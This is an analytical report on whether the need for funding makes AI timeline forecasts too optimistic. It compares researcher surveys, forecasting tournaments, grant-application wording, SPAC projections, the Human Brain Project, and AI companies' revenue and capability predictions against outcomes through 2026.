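The best evidence of what ordinary researchers believed is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which Donald Michie reported in 1973. About 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected one in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that, of the 63 who answered, none expected such a computer within five years and only one within ten. Two years before the survey, however, *Life* had reported that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among researchers.

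The survey is a rough measure because it offered respondents no option between 20 and 50 years, but it still suggests that the famous optimists were unusual. The fifty years ended in 2022, when few people would have said that a machine had adult human intelligence, so the largest group was also the most accurate.

### Surveys of researchers since 2016

AI researchers gain little by naming an early date in an anonymous survey, even if they apply for grants elsewhere. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the answers in June 2023 and found no overall bias, with six milestones ahead of the median forecast and six behind it.

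The researchers had been too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. The six milestones reached early all had a median forecast date of 2026, and most involved language or programming, such as transcribing speech and writing simple Python code. The overdue ones had dates of 2022 or before and included folding laundry, telephone banking and the video game Angry Birds. However, a milestone due in 2026 could be counted in 2023 only if it arrived early.

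AI proved theorems fit for top mathematics journals about 40 years before the median forecast, which was 2066. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and about 740 researchers replied. By the following June, AI had reached nine milestones earlier than forecast and none later. The researchers had given eight of these less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. AI had reached some of them before the survey. An AI program beat top players at poker in 2019, but the median forecast in 2022 for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027.

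Alexander suspects that people answer with a length of time that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the year. The two surveys were six years apart, so every forecast would have moved six years later if people did only this, and none would have moved if they had kept to their original dates. The median change was three years. Researchers can therefore keep pushing dates back even when they have no grant to protect, so the cluster at 16 to 25 years is weaker evidence of self-interest.

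*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Like the earlier surveys, it asked two questions about human-level AI. One was when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other was when they could do the same for every occupation. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* compares the median years given for a 50% chance of each.

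| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The predicted date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in every survey it is at least 69 years later. The change of wording thus moved the answers by much more than the 18 years that separated the two groups of researchers in the AI Impacts database. Anyone comparing groups who answered different questions could easily mistake the effect of wording for bias.

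The researchers' forecasts about mathematics remained far too late. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years before the forecast date.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

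Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, usually on politics and world events. Few of them have a career in AI to promote, so they should be less tempted to exaggerate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in several fields. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. The table gives the probabilities the forecasters had assigned to what happened in AI.

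| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further from the truth on all four questions. These errors are not independent, because a general improvement in language models would raise all four results. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

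An earlier experiment had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and still did in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most forecasts were far more modest than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 60% chance that it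 would do so by 2040.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared several of its forecasts with results up to October 2026. For the first two tests below, he gives his own forecasts and says they were higher than most.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
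| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Events came sooner than forecast in every row. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most had expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Todd's selection covers only some of the panel's forecasts, and he is not a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But the results are public, and his own forecasts were among those that proved too cautious.

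In spring 2026 the panel still expected AI to take more than 20 years to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who were no longer the more cautious group. Their errors about test scores do not prove that these dates are too late. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

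### What a gap between groups can show

The 18-year gap between researchers on human-level AI and other AI researchers could arise without any influence from money. Suppose that a quarter of all AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2033 and three-quarters expect it by 2051. If the more optimistic half choose to work on it, their median will be 2033 and the other half's will be 2051. Real people do not divide so neatly by optimism, which would narrow the gap, but their opinions also vary more than in this example, which would widen it. Armstrong and Sotala often found predictions fifty years apart.

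AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between predictions by researchers on human-level AI and those by other AI researchers as a rough upper limit on the bias from choice of field. By this reasoning, that bias is at most about two decades. A similar comparison might limit the effect of money, but only if the comparison group were free of that effect, and other AI researchers need grants too. If the need for funding made everyone in the field name dates ten years too early, the gap between the two groups would not change.

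People close to the work may also know more. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that company leaders can see the next generation of systems before others do. Experts in the 2022 tournament were more accurate than superforecasters about AI, which fits this explanation. But they were too optimistic about climate technology in the same tournament. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, as one would expect if people enter fields they have high hopes for, but events justified their optimism only in AI.

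A better test would follow the same people over time. Researchers could give their predictions anonymously before they apply for a grant or join a company, and again a year later. If optimists simply choose to enter the field, joining it should not change their predictions. Money might lead them to predict earlier dates, but so might anything they learned in the new job. The study would therefore also need to follow similar researchers who learned the same things without gaining a financial interest.

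## Evidence from grants and investor projections outside AI

There are too few funded AI proposals with clear dates to show how much the need for money changes a forecast. Medical research and company listings offer larger samples, and people seeking money there have a similar reason to sound optimistic. But most studies of these fields don't measure timelines, so they test only parts of the argument.

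### Promotional words in grant applications

In *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts*, Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of projects funded from 1985 to 2020 by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large government funder of medical research. They looked for adjectives that had become more or less common. They counted an adjective as promotional if, in more than 30% of its uses, the writer could have dropped it or chosen a more neutral word without changing the information in the sentence. "Novel", "crucial" and "groundbreaking" all qualified.

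Of the 139 promotional adjectives Millar and colleagues found, 130 became more common between 1985 and 2020. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the 139 rose from 72% to 97%. Their frequency more than doubled, from about 6,000 to 13,000 per million words, while adjectives in general became no more common. These figures may overstate the rise, because the researchers judged each adjective by how applicants used it in 2020 and could have missed words that were promotional in 1985 but later went out of fashion.

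Applicants may also write "innovative" because the NIH tells them that reviewers will score a project's "significance" and "innovation." Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, found that 133 of the same 139 adjectives also became more common in 2.4 million journal abstracts reporting NIH-funded research. They suggest that researchers carry the language of their applications over into their papers. But a general fashion among scientists, largely unrelated to grants, could also explain the pattern.

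Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether promotional words help applications win funding. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the full text of both funded and rejected applications. Most went to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. Researchers at one American university had submitted the rest to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Peng and colleagues compared the applications using the same list of 139 words, and controlled for the applicant's age, gender, publications, citations and earlier grants, and for the length and readability of the text.

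| Funder | Applications | Share funded | Increase in the odds of funding for each extra percentage point of promotional words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | 13,520 | 16.8% | 46% |
| NIH and NSF | 3,210 | 24.0% | About 34% |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for a Novo Nordisk application with a 15% chance of success, 46% higher odds mean a chance of about 20%. Promotional words make up about 1% of a typical application, so an extra percentage point would double their share. Peng and colleagues also report that promotional language can nearly double the chance of funding, from 11% to 21%. By their coefficient, that takes a difference of about two percentage points, roughly the gap between an application with no promotional words and one with twice the usual number.

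The association between promotional words and funding doesn't show that the words helped applicants get funded. Suppose some applicants work in well-run laboratories, where an experienced colleague adds promotional words to every draft and 25% of applications succeed. The others write plainly and succeed 10% of the time. Applications with promotional words would then succeed two and a half times as often, even if the words had no effect on reviewers. Adjusting for publications and earlier grants reduces this problem, but it can't account for differences in the quality of the projects.

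Peng and colleagues found some signs of such differences. Applications with more promotional words cited more unusual combinations of earlier research, a common measure of novelty. But novelty by this measure did not improve an application's chances at Novo Nordisk, so it can't explain the link between promotional words and funding. Projects whose applications used more promotional words also led to papers in more prominent journals. These projects may have been better, or their applicants may have been good at persuading both grant reviewers and journal editors.

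To study how promotional words might work, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique", and used software to rate how positive the text was. Replacing every promotional word lowered the rating for about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF applications. This is weak evidence that the words persuade reviewers by making the tone more positive, because removing favourable words is almost bound to lower the rating, and no reviewer read the altered versions. The ratings also stopped predicting Novo Nordisk's decisions once the analysis included the share of promotional words, which counts somewhat against that explanation. A direct test would be to give reviewers either a plain or a promotional version of the same application, chosen at random.

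The Novo Nordisk applications date from 2015 to 2022, so almost all of them were written before chatbots became popular. If every applicant can now use a chatbot to produce similar promotional wording almost for free, that wording may no longer give anyone an advantage.

None of the 139 words is a date, and an applicant can call a method revolutionary and still honestly estimate that the work will take five years. These studies make it more plausible that presentation influences funders, but they can't show that applicants shorten their timelines.

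### Probabilities that funders attach to grants

The Brier score of 0.217 for Open Philanthropy's predictions about its grants can be split into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the score someone would get by giving every prediction the same probability, the share that came true overall. Here it is almost exactly 0.25, because 382 predictions came true and 361 did not. Resolution measures how well the forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't. Prieto puts it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. This leaves only about 0.004 for calibration error. The staff's probabilities were about right on average but did little to show which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that staff made most of the predictions in seconds or minutes.

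The remaining errors were mostly at the extremes. Events that staff thought very unlikely, giving them an average probability of 6%, happened 12% of the time. Events they gave a 70% to 80% chance happened slightly less than 70% of the time.

GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, found a similar pattern in its own forecasts. Its researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, and 198 had results when GiveWell reviewed them. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), events given a 10% to 20% chance, with an average forecast of 17%, happened 25% of the time, while events with high forecast probabilities happened a little less often than predicted. Staff at both organisations were therefore somewhat too sure that likely events would happen and that unlikely ones would not, which is different from expecting every grant to go well.

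GiveWell also concluded that it and the organisations it works with are often optimistic about timelines. Its calibration figures may not show this, because a forecaster who leaves forecasts open past their deadlines can look well calibrated while being wrong about dates. In January 2022, GiveWell's researchers gave a 60% chance that a water treatment programme would reach a certain level of estimated cost-effectiveness by April 2023. When April came, they had too little new data to update the estimate, so they left the forecast open and planned to score it later.

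All these forecasts come from the funder's side. Applicants know their projects better but have more to gain from sounding confident, so they could be better or worse calibrated than funders. GiveWell's researchers were not applying for the grants, so their optimism about dates probably came mostly from ordinary misjudgement.

### Revenue forecasts in SPAC mergers

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a listed shell company that raises money from investors and then looks for a private business to merge with. Businesses that listed this way routinely published revenue forecasts, while companies making ordinary offerings avoided them because of the legal risk.

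Both sides of a SPAC merger had reasons to forecast high revenue. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (2021), the SPAC's founders wanted shareholders to approve the merger because their pay depended on completing one. The private business could use a high forecast to get a better price.

Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, studied SPAC mergers from 2004 to 2021. About 80% of the businesses published forecasts, which covered four years on average. Among those whose later revenue was available, only 35% met or beat their forecasts. The paper's online appendix groups the forecasts by how far ahead they extend.

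| Forecast for | Forecasts checked | Met or beaten | Average shortfall, as a share of the company's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 102 | 42% | 13% |
| Two years ahead | 39 | 21% | 22% |

If companies were equally likely to exceed or miss their forecasts, about half should have met them. A share as low as 42% would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the one-year forecasts are only weak evidence of optimism. The typical company came very close to its forecast, but 16% fell short by more than a fifth of their assets, and only 6% beat their forecasts by that much. The two-year result would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Both calculations treat the companies as independent, which overstates the evidence because a bad year for the economy could make many of them miss together.

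Space companies had a similar record. SpaceNews reports that, of those that presented forecasts to investors in 2021, only Rocket Lab beat its revenue target for 2022. Planet met its target, Terran Orbital missed by 2%, and the rest missed by much more. All of them, including Rocket Lab, were on course to miss their forecasts for 2023.

Investors seem to have rewarded the boldest forecasts. According to the University at Buffalo's *Investors lose out when investing in ‘blank-check’ SPACs* (2022), people bought more of a SPAC's shares when the target company projected faster growth, and those faster-growth projections were less likely to come true. This pattern could reflect deliberate exaggeration or selection among honest forecasts.

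The SPAC record also can't show that legal protection made companies more optimistic. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) reports that practitioners thought SPACs were popular partly because companies were free to discuss the future. Companies with bold plans and little revenue may therefore have chosen SPACs, while companies with steadier businesses made ordinary offerings. A fair comparison would need forecasts from both groups, but the second group published none.

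### The Human Brain Project

In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said in *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at a TED conference in Oxford, that his team meant to build a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain. The team had already modelled a small part of a rodent's brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said (Markram, 2009), adding that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED in ten years.

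That year the European Commission began planning a competition for "flagship" research projects, each to receive about €1 billion. The Commission wanted to help European industry catch up with the United States in computing. Markram and his partners entered with the Human Brain Project.

The Human Brain Project's grant proposal was more cautious than Markram's talk. As quoted in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the aim was to build computing infrastructure for a worldwide research effort "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". The word "ultimately" set no deadline, but in public Markram continued to promise that the project would simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade.

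In January 2013 the Human Brain Project became one of two winners from six finalists. An announcement quoted by History of Information called the evaluation "rigorous and severe". But Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* reports that the Commission kept the 25 jurors' names secret even after the decision, and that most of them worked outside neuroscience.

Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after Markram lost his place in its leadership, told Scientific American how the promises grew. Someone in a meeting would ask for a more exciting text, and "then you start promising more, and everyone starts repeating it, even the scientists." He thought this feedback loop was very effective with so much money at stake. His account resembles Hans Moravec's description of AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s, but he gave it only a few years after the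 events. He also had a motive to blame earlier managers and officials for the trouble he had inherited.

Markram was probably sincere. He has a son with autism and had said he wanted to see the world through a simulation of his son's brain. Even Scientific American's critical account describes him as earnestly trying to do good science.

It is less clear that the project needed such a bold claim to win. In Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have got the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". But the Commission gave the same amount to the other winner, which had the more ordinary engineering goal of developing industrial uses for graphene, a material that scientists already knew how to make. The four losing proposals would be a better test,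 since they might show whether modest goals usually failed.

In July 2014 neuroscientists published an open letter criticising the project's science and management, and it gathered about 800 signatures. The following March, Commission reviewers told the project to avoid "at all costs creating unrealistic expectations", The Scientist reported. That month a mediation committee of 27 scientists sided with the critics, with two dissenters, and asked for concrete objectives that the project could achieve in the time it had. The project then concentrated on data and software for other brain researchers, and later combined them in a platform called EBRAINS.

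| Claim | Where it appeared | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detailed computer model of the human brain | Markram's talk | July 2019 | Not met |
| Simulation of the human brain at the level of cells | Markram's public statements about the project | About 2023 | Not met |
| Computing infrastructure for brain research | Grant proposal | End of the grant in 2023 | Met |
| Emulation of the brain's computational capabilities | Grant proposal | No date | Impossible to score |

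When the project closed in September 2023, the promise in Markram's talk was more than four years late. One of the project's most detailed models covered a region of the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, and contained about 5 million neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 17,000 times as many.

The funding shortfall explains little of this gap. The project received €607 million, including €406 million from the European Union, of the €1 billion it had been promised. Research Professional News reported in 2015 that national agencies were already reluctant to contribute. But Markram had attached no funding condition to his 2009 forecast, and the missing 39% would hardly have paid for a model thousands of times larger. On the day the forecast fell due, *The Human Brain Project Hasn’t Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019) quoted Markram, who said that political resistance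 had slowed the work considerably but gave no new date.

The European Commission's panel judged the Human Brain Project a success. Pipa and colleagues credit it with a detailed atlas of the brain, more than 3,000 publications and personalised brain models that surgeons are testing in epilepsy patients. They report that it exceeded 9 of its 15 performance targets. But the project set these targets itself, partly to track the use of its research platform, EBRAINS, so they did not measure how far it was from simulating a brain. As with Japan's Fifth Generation project, whether it succeeded depends on whether it is judged against the public vision or the funded plan.

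The project's later history is evidence against the idea that teams must keep raising their promises. It lowered its aims in 2015 and still received money for another eight years. In January 2024 the Commission granted a further €38 million for EBRAINS. However, outside scientists had forced the project to lower its aims, and a team that did so voluntarily might have fared worse.

### Which findings apply to AI

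AI researchers and companies also compete for money, so they have the same reasons to sound optimistic. However, the size of the errors in SPAC forecasts cannot be used to correct AI timelines. A company forecasting next year's revenue knows its product and many of its customers, while a laboratory promising a new ability may not know which method will work. AI has also recently advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so a promise as bold as the typical SPAC forecast might still come true.

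The decline in accuracy between one-year and two-year forecasts is more likely to apply to AI proposals. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme also did better on near-term goals than on distant ones. But Open Philanthropy found no such decline, so the decline may depend on what people choose to predict.

The findings about wording apply best to AI researchers who send written applications to panels of scientists. A large investor can question a company's staff and test its product, so adjectives should matter less.

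Markram's failure is weak evidence about AI timelines, even though he too wanted to build a kind of brain in a computer. His method required detailed knowledge of how real neurons connect, much of which did not exist. AI developers have made their systems more capable without that knowledge.

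## What AI companies tell investors

AI companies now raise far more money than any programme described so far. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. Existing shareholders supplied 23.6 million of them under terms Anthropic (2026) had published two days earlier, so the company itself raised about $91.6 billion before fees.

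AI companies make forecasts in presentations to private investors, in essays and interviews, and in documents for which they are legally liable. Private investors can compare last year's forecast with last year's results before they invest again. Readers of an essay have no such leverage over its author. People who buy newly listed shares can sue if the prospectus misled them.

The forecasts scored below come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's companies or the people who run them. Each was made before 2026, gave a date or duration, and drew wide press coverage at the time. They were chosen without regard to whether they came true. Journalists like bold claims, so the list may still make these people look more reckless than they usually are.

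### Forecasts for private investors

In April 2023 TechCrunch described a presentation that Anthropic was using to raise money. The company wanted up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a model provisionally called Claude-Next, which would be ten times more capable than the best AI of the day and take about 10²⁵ calculations to train.

Anthropic underestimated its fundraising, since Amazon alone had committed $8 billion by November 2024. It reached the planned amount of computing on time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁵ calculations. The training also seems to have cost less than the plan suggested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The phrase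 "ten times more capable" can't be scored because capability has no agreed unit.

Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This gave them a reason to invest immediately, much like the warnings about Japan in the 1980s. It is too early to judge the claim, but companies still seemed to be overtaking one another in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter.

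Revenue is easier to check. Reuters, the New York Times and The Information reported the forecasts below, citing documents or people who knew the companies' plans. Anthropic's results up to June 2026 come from its prospectus, as summarised in Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026). Its later results come from a CNBC report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026).

| Forecast | Made | Result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
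| OpenAI: revenue of $1 billion in 2024 | December 2022 | $3.7 billion | Met, almost four times over |
| OpenAI: $11.6 billion in 2025 | September 2024 | About $13 billion | Met |
| Anthropic: a yearly rate of $850 million by the end of 2024 | December 2023 | About $1 billion | Met |
| Anthropic: $2.2 billion in 2025 | February 2025 | $4.6 billion | Met, twice over |
| Anthropic: at best, $34.5 billion in 2027 | February 2025 | $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Met about a year early |
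| Anthropic: a yearly rate of $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026 | October 2025 | $46 billion in the second quarter | Met early |

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $185 million a day. At that pace, its revenue for the year would have passed its best-case forecast for all of 2027 about a week into October.

Most companies that listed through SPACs, by contrast, missed their revenue forecasts. The difference may be partly because AI companies return to investors so often. A founder who expects to raise money again within a year has good reason to give a figure the company can beat, which corresponds to a large k in the model of strategic misstatement. But surprise may matter more, since nobody plans for revenue to grow from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025.

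The two companies are also the most successful of their kind. Inflection AI, a rival chatbot company, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the next year. A fair average would include what Inflection and similar companies told their investors.

The companies also underestimated their costs. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion in cash by the end of 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it once underestimated how much computing it would need. Some of the extra spending results from higher demand, so it isn't purely bad news for investors. But an investor who had trusted the companies' sales and cost forecasts would have underestimated both their sales and how much more money they would ask for.

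### Public predictions about what AI can do

Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, have all publicly predicted what AI would be able to do by a certain date. Predictions that something "may" or "could" happen can't turn out false, so this report doesn't count them as successes.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2021 | Within five years, programs will read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Met about three years early |
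| Amodei, August 2023 | In two or three years, AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2026 | Impossible to score: "could" |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce | December 2025 | Impossible to score: "may" |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
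| Amodei, March 2025 | AI may write essentially all code in a year | March 2026 | Impossible to score: "may" |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Powerful AI will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that can find novel insights will likely arrive in 2026 | December 2026 | Met on time |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI aims to have an automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Impossible to score: no public test |
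| Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | December 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have a million robotaxis on the road next year | December 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI will be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | July 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 | Missed |

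Only two of the seven claims that can be scored came true on time, while the companies met all six of their revenue forecasts. Musk made four of the five claims that failed, so the table is better evidence about him than about the industry.

Whether Amodei was right about the 90% depends on whose code he meant. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and most listeners would have thought he meant software in general, where people still wrote most of the code in September 2025. In October he said the figure was already true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. If he meant only those companies, he was at most about a month late. But anyone planning a career in programming would have needed a forecast about software in general.

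Altman's January prediction about agents looked poor at first. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Companies did use agents to write software in 2025, and Altman's wording would fit either a small or a large change in their output.

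The index also helps to assess Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, made in the announcement of its recommendations to the US government. Anthropic said such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person doing digital work, work on complex tasks for hours, days or weeks like a highly capable employee, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections. AI's recent results in mathematics are strong evidence of the first ability in one discipline. But its work was good enough on only four in ten of the index's projects, and a freelancer with that record would struggle to stay in business. If the forecast fails in early 2027, it will be because AI lacks breadth and reliability, and the forecast will have missed by much less than most independent forecasters expected in 2025.

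Anthropic was also firmer in this announcement than Amodei had been in the essay it cited. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Five months later, the company wrote that "we expect" it by early 2027. Anthropic addressed the announcement to officials it wanted to act quickly, for example on electricity for data centres. This is a small example of a company giving a firmer date to people who control resources, although new evidence in those months might have made Anthropic more confident.

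In 2021 Altman predicted that AI would make new scientific discoveries in the decades after 2031. AI made such discoveries at least five years before that period began. He was already running a company that needed large sums when he made the prediction, so the need for money did not make all his dates too early.

Musk's promise of a million robotaxis looks the most like a sales pitch. He made it at an event for investors in April 2019, and Tesla raised more than $2 billion in early May. The company began carrying paying passengers in one city in June 2025, with an employee in each car. As for the drive across the United States, a Tesla owner reported completing one at the end of 2025 without taking over from the software, though the owner supervised it and charged the car.

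In 2021 Tesla's investors heard a more optimistic forecast from Musk than a regulator heard from the company's engineers. In January Musk told investors he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a person that year. In March, according to a memo by California's motor vehicle department, the director of Tesla's Autopilot software told officials that a tweet by Musk did not "match engineering reality". He said that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, and Tesla could not say whether that rate would lead to full autonomy by the end of the year. The memo doesn't show that Musk disbelieved his own forecast, since people often extrapolate too far in good faith.

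Elon Musk's predictions about human-level AI are slight evidence that he was sincere. His 2020 forecast was a warning, made three years before he founded his AI company, xAI, and it was just as wrong as the one he made in 2024, when xAI was raising billions.

### What the law punishes

American securities law distinguishes statements about the future from statements about the present. Forward-looking statements include projections of revenue or other results, management's plans and objectives (such as those for new products), and the assumptions behind any of these. "We will have a million robotaxis next year" is forward-looking, but "Our software completes 90% of orders without human help" is a claim about the present, even in the same speech.

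The safe harbour's main protections cover forecasts that come with meaningful warnings and forecasts that the speaker did not know were false. Shareholders who sue a listed company over a failed forecast usually have to overcome both protections, and the second is very hard to overcome when the speaker is an optimist. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a shareholder suit over Tesla's statements about self-driving, in part because the law protected several of the statements as forward-looking.

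A company selling shares to the public for the first time doesn't have this protection. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over any materially false or misleading statement in the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Judges still take specific warnings into account, and an honest opinion is not false merely because events turned out differently. But in 2015 the Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written in its prospectus that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, it might have had to show a court what it based that expectation on and which of its researchers disagreed.

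The law also limits publicity before an offering. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a draft to the regulator, it gave no price or number of shares, and cited the rule that allows such a brief notice.

The safe harbour generally covers only companies that already file public reports, so it did not protect Anthropic's presentations to private investors in 2023. The ordinary ban on securities fraud did apply, but disappointed investors would have had to prove that the company had misled them intentionally or recklessly, and Anthropic's investors have had little reason to be disappointed.

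Regulators and prosecutors have brought several cases over false claims about AI, and the best-known ones concern what companies said their AI was already doing. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which had advertised uses of AI that they did not have. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, whose system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants needed human help with most orders. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed its customers' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

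A founder who had told the same investors that AI *would* complete the purchases within two years would have faced much less legal risk. Companies therefore have a legal reason to express optimism as a forecast, except in a first prospectus, where it is safer to leave forecasts out.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Mowshowitz read it closely and lists ten main takeaways, none of which gives a date for powerful AI. He would hardly have overlooked a prediction of Nobel-level AI within months, so Anthropic probably did not repeat the forecast it made in 2025.

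*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development until after" it happens. That month Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips the abilities of its makers, had already begun. The two statements are compatible, since someone can believe that a great change has begun and still be unable to measure it, but an audience is more likely to remember Clark's.

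| Subject | Essays, interviews and presentations | Prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | Faster progress may go unnoticed until later |
| Danger to humanity | Amodei: a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| Code written by AI | Amodei: 90%, then perhaps essentially all | "A large and growing share of our code" |
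| Revenue | Up to $34.5 billion in 2027 | Past results |

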